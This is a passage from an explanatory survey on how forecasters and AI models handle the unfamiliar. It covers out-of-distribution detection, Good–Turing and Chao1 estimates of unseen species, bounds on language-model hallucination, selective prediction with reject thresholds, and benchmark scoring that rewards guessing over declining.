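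To find out how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from familiar and unfamiliar images. Ordinary detectors are trained without the unfamiliar ones. Even with features from DINOv2, a large vision model trained on images from the internet, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score on a difficult dataset. They call this shortfall irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might have extracted more from the same features. Ordinary detectors did worse still, largely because they had no way of identifying which features mattered. The most useful features for detecting one unfamiliar dataset were often unhelpful for another.

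The usual remedies have similar limits. Measures of epistemic uncertainty, including disagreement within an ensemble, reflect uncertainty about which known class is correct. In one test, such a measure became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the familiar training set grew, because uncertainty about the model's parameters shrank. Adding an "anything else" class works only if its examples resemble what turns up later. A model trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. Training a model to give uncertain predictions on a large set of other images improved detection on most benchmarks, but reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered versions of familiar images.

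Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that one widely used benchmark included a class from the training data in its "unfamiliar" set. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper also found a large gap between ordinary detectors and ones trained on unfamiliar data, which supports Li and colleagues' main criticism.

The best reply to that criticism is Guérin and colleagues' earlier argument that users mainly need to know when an answer is wrong. On this view, low confidence about a photograph of several objects is useful, even though the photograph is familiar. Li and colleagues also report that a language model trained on one set of sentence pairs accepted more than 95% of pairs from another set without flagging them. In both sets, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or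 does neither, so accepting the new pairs is a mistake only if the model gets them wrong. But the reply does not help with the dogs. A classifier that knows only aeroplanes, cats and trucks gives a wrong answer for every dog, and neither its confidence nor its features reliably indicate the error.

A detector might recognise unknown objects better by using an earlier stage of the network. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) proposes reading the last layer before the part built only for the known classes, since later layers are not trained to preserve what makes an unknown object different. This could help only if the earlier layers have learned features general enough to distinguish the unknown object.

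### What is unfamiliar to a language model

Unlike a cat-and-dog classifier, a language model trained on much of the public internet has no list of known classes, and outsiders seldom know exactly what text it was trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) therefore uses a small model trained from scratch on computer-generated children's stories with essentially no spelling mistakes. The model processes text one character at a time, and a story with typos clearly differs from its training data, whereas typos are common in the data of a model trained on the internet. For internet-trained models, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists a change of language and highly specialised jargon among the shifts that can cause a sudden loss of accuracy.

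Familiar wording is also a poor guide to whether the model knows the answer. The question about Noetherian rings contains terms that a beginner has never met, but it is standard textbook material for a language model. A question about the habitat of an invented animal may use only ordinary words apart from the animal's name, yet no training text could contain the answer. The model could detect the problem only by recognising that it does not know the name.

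Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, used invented entities of this kind to test twelve measures of uncertainty on Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023. They scored how well each measure picked out poor answers, with 1 for perfect selection and 0 for random, and counted "I don't know" as the best possible answer. For unfamiliar questions, they favour measures based on the density of the model's features in their abstract. But the experiment gives little reason to prefer density measures, because the results depended on who graded the answers. When another language model graded them, one density measure scored 0.41, while a measure of the model's average uncertainty about each successive word scored −0.13. When people graded a sample, the density measure scored 0.33 and the word-by-word measure 0.71.

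A task can also be unfamiliar when its words and facts are well known. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, yet fail when the goal, the form of interaction or an unstated assumption changes. It treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution of tasks, so an exam that deducts marks for wrong answers counts as different from one that rewards guessing, even if the questions are identical. A detector that examined only the questions would miss this change. The model's answers also influence what users ask next, so its inputs may drift away from any fixed set of test questions.

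## Estimating what has never been observed or thought of

A detector can flag an unfamiliar input only after it arrives, but a forecaster may also want to know in advance how often something new will turn up. Statisticians can often estimate the total probability of all the kinds of event not yet observed, called the missing mass, without knowing what any of them are. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

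### The share seen exactly once

Suppose that a naturalist catches 100 butterflies of 45 species on an island.

| Times the species turned up | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species follows from a short argument:

1. Choose one of the 100 butterflies at random and pretend that it came last.
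2. It would have been new at that point if none of the other 99 shared its species. This is true only of butterflies whose species turned up exactly once.
3. There are 20 of these "singletons", so the chosen butterfly had a 20% chance of being new.
4. If the order of the catch is random, the butterfly that really came last had the same chance. The next one should have nearly the same chance too.

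The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is therefore the number of singletons divided by the number of observations. *On species richness and rarefaction* derives the same result algebraically. The estimate needs a fairly large sample. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026, gives a guarantee for any source of independent observations. With 10,000 observations, the estimate is within about 5 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time. The guaranteed margin widens to 52 points with 100 observations, though the error is usually much smaller.

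The missing mass does not show how many unseen species share it. Chao1, the statistician Anne Chao's estimate of that number, also uses the number of species seen twice. If all species were equally common and each was seen λ times on average, the number seen once would be about λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice would be about λ/2 times the number seen once. On the island, 20 species were seen once and 10 were seen twice, so λ is 1 and about 20 species remain unseen. In general, the estimate is the square of the number seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. If only two species had been seen twice, the estimate would be about 100 unseen species, although the missing mass would still be 20%.

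Chao1 is best read as a lower bound, because some species are rarer than others and the rarest are the most likely to be missed. *Saved in translation* applies it to medieval French and Dutch literature, treating each text as a species and each surviving copy as a sighting. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) tested simple methods based on singletons in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* and found that they tended to underestimate the total when the sample was small and the species varied greatly in abundance.

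A collector may care less about how many species exist than about how many new ones another trip would find. The naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher the second question in the 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) describes the classical answer, by Good and George Toulmin. For a second trip of the same length, their formula adds the number of species seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. On the island, this gives 20 − 10 + 5 − 5 + 5 = 15 new species among the next 100 butterflies. For a trip three times as long, the formula multiplies these terms by 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243, and predicts an impossible 915 new species among 300 butterflies.

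Later methods avoid such absurdities by giving less weight to the later terms. Even so, *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) proves that no method can predict reliably beyond a new sample about log *n* times as large as the old one, where *n* is the size of the old sample. Doubling that factor therefore requires squaring the sample size, for example from 100 observations to 10,000.

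Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, went well past this limit when they estimated how many theorems and diseases language models knew but had not yet named. They asked for 20 theorems at a time, up to 30,000 times. GPT-4o named 702 theorems that the researchers could verify, and they estimated that it knew 1,189. Across models and topics, the models named between 19% and 100% of the estimated totals. These figures are rough at best, because the researchers extrapolated a hundredfold, far more than the natural logarithm of 600,000 answers (about 13), and because the 20 theorems in one reply are not independent draws.

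### When the next observation comes from elsewhere

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that future observations come from the same source as past ones. The naturalist's 20% does not apply to another island, or to the same island in another season. A student who has done 100 exercises from an algebra textbook and noted which theorem each one needed can estimate how likely the next exercise is to need a new theorem. Someone who has only done arithmetic has no observations for estimating how much ring theory they are missing.

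The estimate can also fail on a single island if the observations depend on one another. If butterflies always fly in pairs of the same species and the net always catches both, there will be no singletons, so the estimated missing mass will be zero however many species remain unseen. In Eriksson's extreme case, a set of animals all live in one cave, so explorers discover all of them or none. For less extreme cases, Eriksson suggests treating each day's catch, instead of each butterfly, as an independent observation.

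Sorting mistakes also distort the estimate, because they tend to be concentrated among singletons. Schmitz and Rahmann point out that errors in reading DNA add nonexistent microbes to the data, most of which appear only once. Leaving them in inflates the estimate, but laboratories that delete all singletons as probable errors reduce it to zero.

### Facts that a language model has seen once

Singletons also limit the accuracy of a language model that has just finished pretraining, the stage when it learns to imitate a large body of text. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved the first version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from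 other facts. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The model can memorise the birthdays that appear once in its training data. The share of such birthdays gives a Good–Turing estimate of how often new text from the same source would include a birthday missing from that data. A model that imitates the source closely will try to state these missing birthdays about 20% of the time. It has nothing to base the dates on, so it will be right about once in 365 attempts.

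The exact bound holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples *N*, and *E* is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. If *s* is 20%, the error rate is at least 19% minus *δ* with a billion examples and at least 15% minus *δ* with ten million. With 100,000 examples, the bound is uninformative. The bound could not be much higher, because a model that memorised every fact it saw and guessed uniformly at random about the rest would have an error rate close to *s*.

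The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration in an unusual sense. It is the difference between how often the model's output and real text contain answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/*E*. It does not depend on how sure the model says it is. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could imitate the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

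The bound therefore applies only to pretrained models that have had no further training, and to questions asked as often as they come up in the training text, so Einstein's birthday counts for more than an obscure person's. It does not apply to facts that follow from other facts. For example, a model that has never seen the question about Noetherian rings can still work out the answer from definitions and known examples.

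A model could avoid all of these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever a birthday was missing from its training data. This is a valid answer under the theorem, but a model that imitates text will give it only as often as it appears in the text. A model that abstained whenever it lacked the birthday would have a large *δ*, since it would no longer match the text, but its stated confidence could still be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the claim that such errors are inevitable, though Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing.

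Departing from the training text is not enough. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied the original version of the theorem, which has no questions, and proved that a model can be sure of avoiding errors only if it makes no statements beyond those in its training data. They assume that true statements are rare among plausible ones and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so almost any new statement is false. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model that has learned to add can produce new, correct sums.

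*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the theory on very simple models that choose each item based on the one before it. The models were trained on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The singleton rate alone would imply a rise twice as steep, but miscalibration also rose, which lowers the bound.

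Miao and Kearns then deliberately worsened miscalibration. Late in the training of T5-Small, a small language model, on invented biographies, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, and false statements fell by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas it would have kept improving under ordinary training. They attribute the drop to the model more often stating facts it had learned well. Two GPT-2 models made fewer false statements when the repetition came early in training and more when it came late.

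A developer with access to the training data can therefore estimate how often a pretrained model will invent a fact of a given kind. This estimate is an average error rate and does not show which answers are invented. To identify those, the model would have to detect which people are missing from its training data.

### Gaps that no count reveals

Singletons can't help someone who is listing the ways a machine could fail, because the list is not a sample. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice what such a list omits in *Fault Trees* (1978). Participants saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with six named branches and a seventh called "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Other groups saw the diagram with three of the named branches removed. The causes on those branches now belonged under "all other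 problems", so its share should have grown by the amount the first group had given those three branches.

| Branches removed | "All other problems" should have received | It received |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61.1% | 22.7% |

Most of the omitted branches' share went to the branches that remained. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% when the diagram omitted the starting system, ignition and vandalism. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions, though they had less reason to rely on the diagram than other participants, who might reasonably have assumed that it included the main causes. Splitting one branch into two also made its causes seem more important. A forecaster's estimate for "something else" may therefore depend more on the list's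 layout than on the causes it omits.

Physicists have also underestimated the error in their own measurements. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared historical values of constants such as the speed of light with later, more accurate ones, and found that the stated margins of error were consistently too small. In 1929, the recommended value for the speed of light was 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. In 1941 it was 299,776, with the same margin. The value accepted today is 299,792, which is within the margin for 1929 but differs from the 1941 figure by about four times the margin. Repeating a measurement reveals random error but not an unnoticed fault in the apparatus or method, because the fault shifts every reading the same way. Physicists therefore have to judge how much to allow for such faults.

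### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a correction for mistakes that nobody has found. If experts calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, that figure is the risk only if their argument is sound. The overall risk also includes the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the risk in that case. Suppose that the argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed and that the risk would then be 1%:

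1. The argument is sound with probability 99.9%, which contributes 0.999 × 1 in a billion, or about 1 in a billion.
2. It is flawed with probability 0.1%, which contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000.
3. The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the stated risk.

Almost all of the total comes from the second step, so a calculation that gave a much lower probability would hardly change it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Even with that figure, if the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw stayed the same, the total would still be 1 in 100,000.

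Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate the chance of a flaw. One is to use the rate at which journals retract papers. In a large biomedical database the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model gave a rate of 0.1% to 1% if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. These rates exclude the many serious errors that never lead to a retraction. Another way is to count the steps in an argument. One safety argument for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had about 30, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

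That argument did contain a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found after the collider had been running for five years. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Their corrected analysis still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The case shows that experts can miss a flaw and that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. A forecaster who uses the rates of retractions and arithmetic errors to estimate the chance of a flaw will therefore overestimate the risk, unless they also lower the risk they assume if the argument is flawed.

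That risk is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. A forecaster could start with what they would have believed before reading the argument, then consider whether the disaster has a plausible mechanism and what other evidence remains. In their own example, Ord and colleagues set the risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, which gives a total of about one in a million. Setting it at one in a million would give a total of only 2 in a billion. The correction shows convincingly that one in a billion is too precise a claim, but the figure that replaces it may rest on as little evidence as a beginner's 50% about rings.

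Adding a second argument helps more than making the first more precise. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1 in 90 million. Giddings and Mangano layered their arguments this way in their safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider. They first argued that black holes would decay. Any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would then have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays, evidently without harm. Even if black holes could lose their charge, dangerous ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. But arguments that rely on the same physics can fail together, so multiplying their chances of failure exaggerates the benefit.

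The same correction applies to the Good–Turing estimate, whose weak point is the assumption that the source stays the same. Suppose the next butterfly has a 5% chance of coming from a different island, where 90% of butterflies would be new to the naturalist. An estimated missing mass of 20% then rises only to 23.5%, but an estimate of 0.1% rises to 4.6%, nearly all of it from the possible change of island.

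## When to decline to answer: selective prediction

A forecaster can use the missing mass to estimate how often something new will turn up, but must still decide whether to answer each question. Selective prediction means answering only when confidence passes a threshold.

### The threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the chance of being right.

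1. Answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) on average.
2. Declining earns 0, so answering is better when *p* > (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).
3. Multiplying both sides by 1 − *t* gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

A forecaster should answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, which depends on the penalty for errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 3, *t* is 0.75. Someone who is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and someone who is 70% sure loses 0.2. If errors carry no penalty, *t* is 0 and any guess is worth making.

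The rule comes from C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that, in Chow's version, the machine should reject whenever the expected loss from an error exceeds the loss from rejecting. The scoring above is equivalent. With *t* at 0.75, declining scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 4 points less, so the loss from declining is a quarter of the loss from an error.

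*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is the best one only if the stated confidence is the true chance of being right, and proposes a separate threshold for each class when the probabilities contain errors. By the same logic, a student who overrates their algebra but not their history should require more confidence before answering an algebra question than a history question.

### Coverage and selective risk

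Coverage is the share of questions that a forecaster answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering usually raises both, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve.

In the table, two invented people, Fay and Gus, give the same ten answers with different levels of confidence. Each row shows the result of giving the answer in that row and all those above it, and withholding the rest.

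| Fay's confidence | Gus's confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk | Points if *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | right | 10% | 0% | 1 |
| 92% | 98% | right | 20% | 0% | 2 |
| 88% | 97% | wrong | 30% | 33% | −1 |
| 85% | 96% | right | 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 83% | 95% | right | 50% | 20% | 1 |
| 80% | 94% | right | 60% | 17% | 2 |
| 77% | 93% | right | 70% | 14% | 3 |
| 45% | 90% | wrong | 80% | 25% | 0 |
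| 35% | 88% | right | 90% | 22% | 1 |
| 20% | 80% | wrong | 100% | 30% | −2 |

Fay and Gus have the same curve because they rank their answers in the same order. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) makes the same point about networks, whose confidence scores only have to rank answers well and need not be real probabilities.

The right threshold depends on calibration. Fay's average confidence in her top seven answers is 86%, and six of the seven are right. With a threshold of 75%, she gives only those seven and earns 3 points, the maximum on this curve. Gus is overconfident, so with the same threshold he gives all ten answers and loses 2 points. Someone who knew his record could set his threshold at 92%, and he would earn 3 points too.

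A perfect ranking would put all seven right answers first, giving no errors at 70% coverage. But a forecaster who knows little would still be of little use, because it would have to decline most questions. Kotte (2026) calculates the smallest share that any method must decline in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* If a share *μ* of all answers would be wrong and the target error rate among the answers given is a smaller share *α*, the minimum is (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*), which assumes that every declined answer is wrong. For Fay and Gus, with 30% wrong and a target of 10%, it is 22%. The language models that Kotte tested got about 80% of one set of factual questions wrong, so they would have to decline at least 78% of it to meet the same target.

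Models rank their answers by confidence imperfectly, so a model that withholds its least confident answers also withholds many right ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them. Yona and colleagues would rather the model give doubtful answers and hedge them honestly, which keeps the information and makes the errors less harmful.

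### Guaranteeing an error rate

Ten answers are too few to show that a threshold will keep errors below a target. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method makes allowance for luck:

1. Collect questions with known answers that played no part in training, and record the model's confidence and whether it was right.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers above it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. With 95% certainty, this is the rate at which so few errors would turn up only 5% of the time.
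4. Choose the lowest threshold whose bound meets the target.

Suppose that the target is 10%.

| Threshold | Held-out answers above it | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 2 | 2% | 6.2% |
| 80% | 200 | 12 | 6% | 9.5% |
| 70% | 280 | 25 | 8.9% | about 12% |

The forecaster should use 80%. The observed rate at 70% is also below the target, but that could easily be luck. Trying many thresholds makes a lucky result more likely, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide the 5% allowance among the thresholds they try. Another solution is to start with the strictest threshold and stop at the first failure. Strict targets need a lot of data with either method. Certifying an error rate of 5% takes at least 59 answers without a mistake.

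Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to image classifiers. One network got about 6.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs wrong when it classified all of them. When it declined to classify 21% of them, its error rate on the rest fell below 1%. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five. They guaranteed, with 99.9% certainty, an error rate of at most 2% while the network answered for almost 60% of the images.

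Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, do the same for language models, measuring uncertainty by how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning. Llama-3.1-8B got 11.5% of a set of trivia questions wrong. With a target error rate of 5%, it answered 72% of them and got 4.2% of those wrong, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. For Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of a set of common-sense questions wrong, no threshold met the 5% target in any split, and the method reported the target as unattainable. Their proof doesn't strictly cover the published procedure. It applies to a list of thresholds fixed in advance, with the allowance divided among them, whereas the procedure tries every observed score with the full allowance and continues after failures.

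### Why the guarantee lapses outside the forecaster's field

All such guarantees require new questions to come from the same source as the held-out ones. They limit the error rate over all the answers given, not the chance of error on a particular question.

If none of the held-out questions concerns ring theory, a beginner who is 95% sure of every claim about rings, and always wrong, could have the same held-out record as an algebraist who is 95% sure and right. The method would give both the same threshold and guarantee. If users then asked only about rings, the beginner's error rate would be 100%.

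*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) shows that when the distribution of questions changes, the share of all questions answered wrongly can exceed the guaranteed level by at most the distance between the old and new distributions. If one new question in ten comes from a field missing from the held-out set, the excess is at most ten percentage points. If every new question does, the limit is 100 percentage points, so the guarantee no longer rules out any error rate.

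Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained an early language model to answer questions about Wikipedia articles by finding the answer in a passage of text. They then tested it on an even mix of similar questions and questions from another dataset. When the model gave an answer 60% confidence, it was right about 80% of the time on the familiar questions and 45% of the time on the others, so no single confidence threshold for answering suited both.

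Declining every unfamiliar question would have been too cautious, since the model got 40% to 50% of the questions right on most of the new datasets. Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second, simpler model to predict errors, using examples from the original dataset and from a new dataset other than the one used for testing. This raised the share of questions the model could answer at 80% accuracy from 48% to 56%. A perfect ranking of its answers would have allowed 75%. The second model helped most when the two new datasets were similar. Passage length was one of its most useful inputs and differs greatly between datasets, so it may partly have learned to identify which dataset a question came from.

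### Carrying a threshold to new questions

The problem persists in newer models. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a selector to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, and set its thresholds on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They then applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions.

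| Threshold | Highest error rate worth accepting | Error rate on TriviaQA | Error rate on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 35% | 16% | 46% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 11% | 34% |

On NQ-Open, the selector scored worse than it would have by declining every question. Its ranking was still fairly good, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.85 on TriviaQA, so much of the loss came from thresholds that no longer suited the questions. Strict grading also exaggerated the failure. A partial human review found that the grader had rejected many valid answers, and correcting those errors brought the score close to zero.

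Certified thresholds can also fail when applied to a new dataset. Kotte tested 16 combinations in which a threshold set on one dataset was used on another, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), a threshold set for a 5% error rate on arithmetic led to 14.8% on word problems, though one set on word problems led to only 5.1% on arithmetic.

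A better confidence score helps somewhat. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested two small multiple-choice models under changes such as new subjects and reworded options. Thresholds on the top option's probability exceeded the target error rate of 10% in 15 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 5 of 27 for the larger. A learned score that also considered the number of options and the gap between the top two reduced these failures to 5 and 3. But on two new tasks, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident in. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, so that every possible answer was wrong, their full system still answered about 60% of the time.

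Selective prediction can fail when a model gets almost everything wrong. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes a small model that labels names in financial text. On familiar text, keeping only the 40% of sentences whose labels had the highest confidence cut the share with labeling errors from 34% to below 2%. On the least familiar text, about 95% of sentences had labeling errors, and no confidence signal could identify a reliable group large enough to be useful.

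Each remedy requires some knowledge of the new questions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows how to give more weight to the kinds of held-out questions that have become more common, provided the developer knows how the mix has changed. Large changes require larger samples, and weighting can't make up for a kind of question that the held-out set lacks.

Another remedy is to adjust the threshold as feedback arrives. In Kotte's tests, this cut violations from 60% to 4% under gradual drift but failed on the same 14 of 16 moves to a new dataset. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports a feedback method that stayed within its target on streams where fixed thresholds failed, but those streams only reordered the evaluation questions and included none from a new field. Feedback also comes too late to help with the first question outside the forecaster's competence.

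### Two reasons to decline

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, where a model declines because several answers remain plausible for a familiar kind of input, from novelty rejection, where it declines because the input is unlike its training data. A classifier's confidence mainly reflects ambiguity, so a rule that rejects only low-confidence inputs can miss novel ones.

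Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove that the best rule adds the two together. The model should answer if

*r* + *k* × *o* < *c*

Here *r* is the expected error if the input is familiar, *o* is the odds that it is unfamiliar, *c* is the penalty for declining, and *k* is how much larger the penalty is for answering an unfamiliar input than for declining it. If unfamiliar inputs never occur, *o* is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

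Suppose that the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for declining, and that every answer to an unfamiliar question is wrong, so that *k* is 0.75. The model should then decline any question whose sum is above 0.25. A familiar question with a 30% chance of error has a sum of 0.30, so the model should decline it. Another question has a 2% chance of error if it is familiar, but the odds that it is unfamiliar are 1 to 2. Its sum is 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.395, so the model should decline that too. A threshold applied only to the model's 98% confidence would let the answer through.

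For deciding whether to answer, the sum is a single number that can be compared with a single threshold. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) takes this approach, using one score to tell right predictions from wrong ones under any kind of shift. In the example, the overall chance of being right is ⅔ × 98%, or 65%, which is below 75%, so Chow's rule gives the same verdict once confidence includes the chance of being out of one's depth.

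That chance is hard to estimate. When Saeed and colleagues added a measure of unfamiliarity to their learned score, violations rose, because distance from the training data was associated with errors in some new settings but not in others.

Even a correct overall probability doesn't show why a forecaster should decline, and the reason determines what should happen next. A forecaster with a 75% threshold declines all three questions that get the answer "50%", although a toss would settle the one about the coin from the box and an algebraist could settle the one about Noetherian rings.

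## Whether language models decline when they do not know

A threshold for answering helps only if the model applies it. Most tests of language models reward guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues, who proved the singleton bound for models that have only been pretrained, argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring helps explain why models still guess after further training.

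### Why accuracy scoring never rewards declining

The argument is short:

1. A test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else.
2. Declining therefore scores 0 for certain.
3. At least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving it scores more than 0 on average.
4. Whatever the model believes about the question, declining is never its best response.

On a test that counts only correct answers, a blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while declining to answer scores zero. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so a method that makes a model decline more often can appear to make it worse.

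Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tested each model both with no instruction about scoring and with an instruction to make its best guess because only right answers count.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
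| o4-mini | guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini has the higher accuracy despite making almost four times as many errors. With it, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right, a success rate of 9%, compared with 43% on the questions it had chosen to answer. This suggests that it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, though it also missed about a quarter of the right answers it could have given.

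Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

The proof is about the best strategy for a test and doesn't establish how training affects a model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, even though its models are ranked on the same leaderboards as other developers' models. Developers can resist the incentive to guess if they accept somewhat lower scores.

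### Telling the model what an error costs

Taking off marks for wrong answers is an old remedy, but a model can't adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given. The right penalty also varies, because an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" tests, in which each question includes its own scoring rule. The prompt might specify a 3-point penalty for an error or, equivalently, 75% of the credit for declining. Under the threshold rule, the model should then answer only if its confidence is above 75%.

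A February 2026 study tested four leading models of the time on SimpleQA, with and without a simple check in which the model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table gives results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
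|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. When the prompt stated how answers would be scored, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty for errors, however, the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that chose the better of the two answers, so the improvement in that case came from a second attempt rather than from declining.

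Stating the penalty changed the models' behaviour even without the check. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models generally declined more questions as the penalty rose, but at 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

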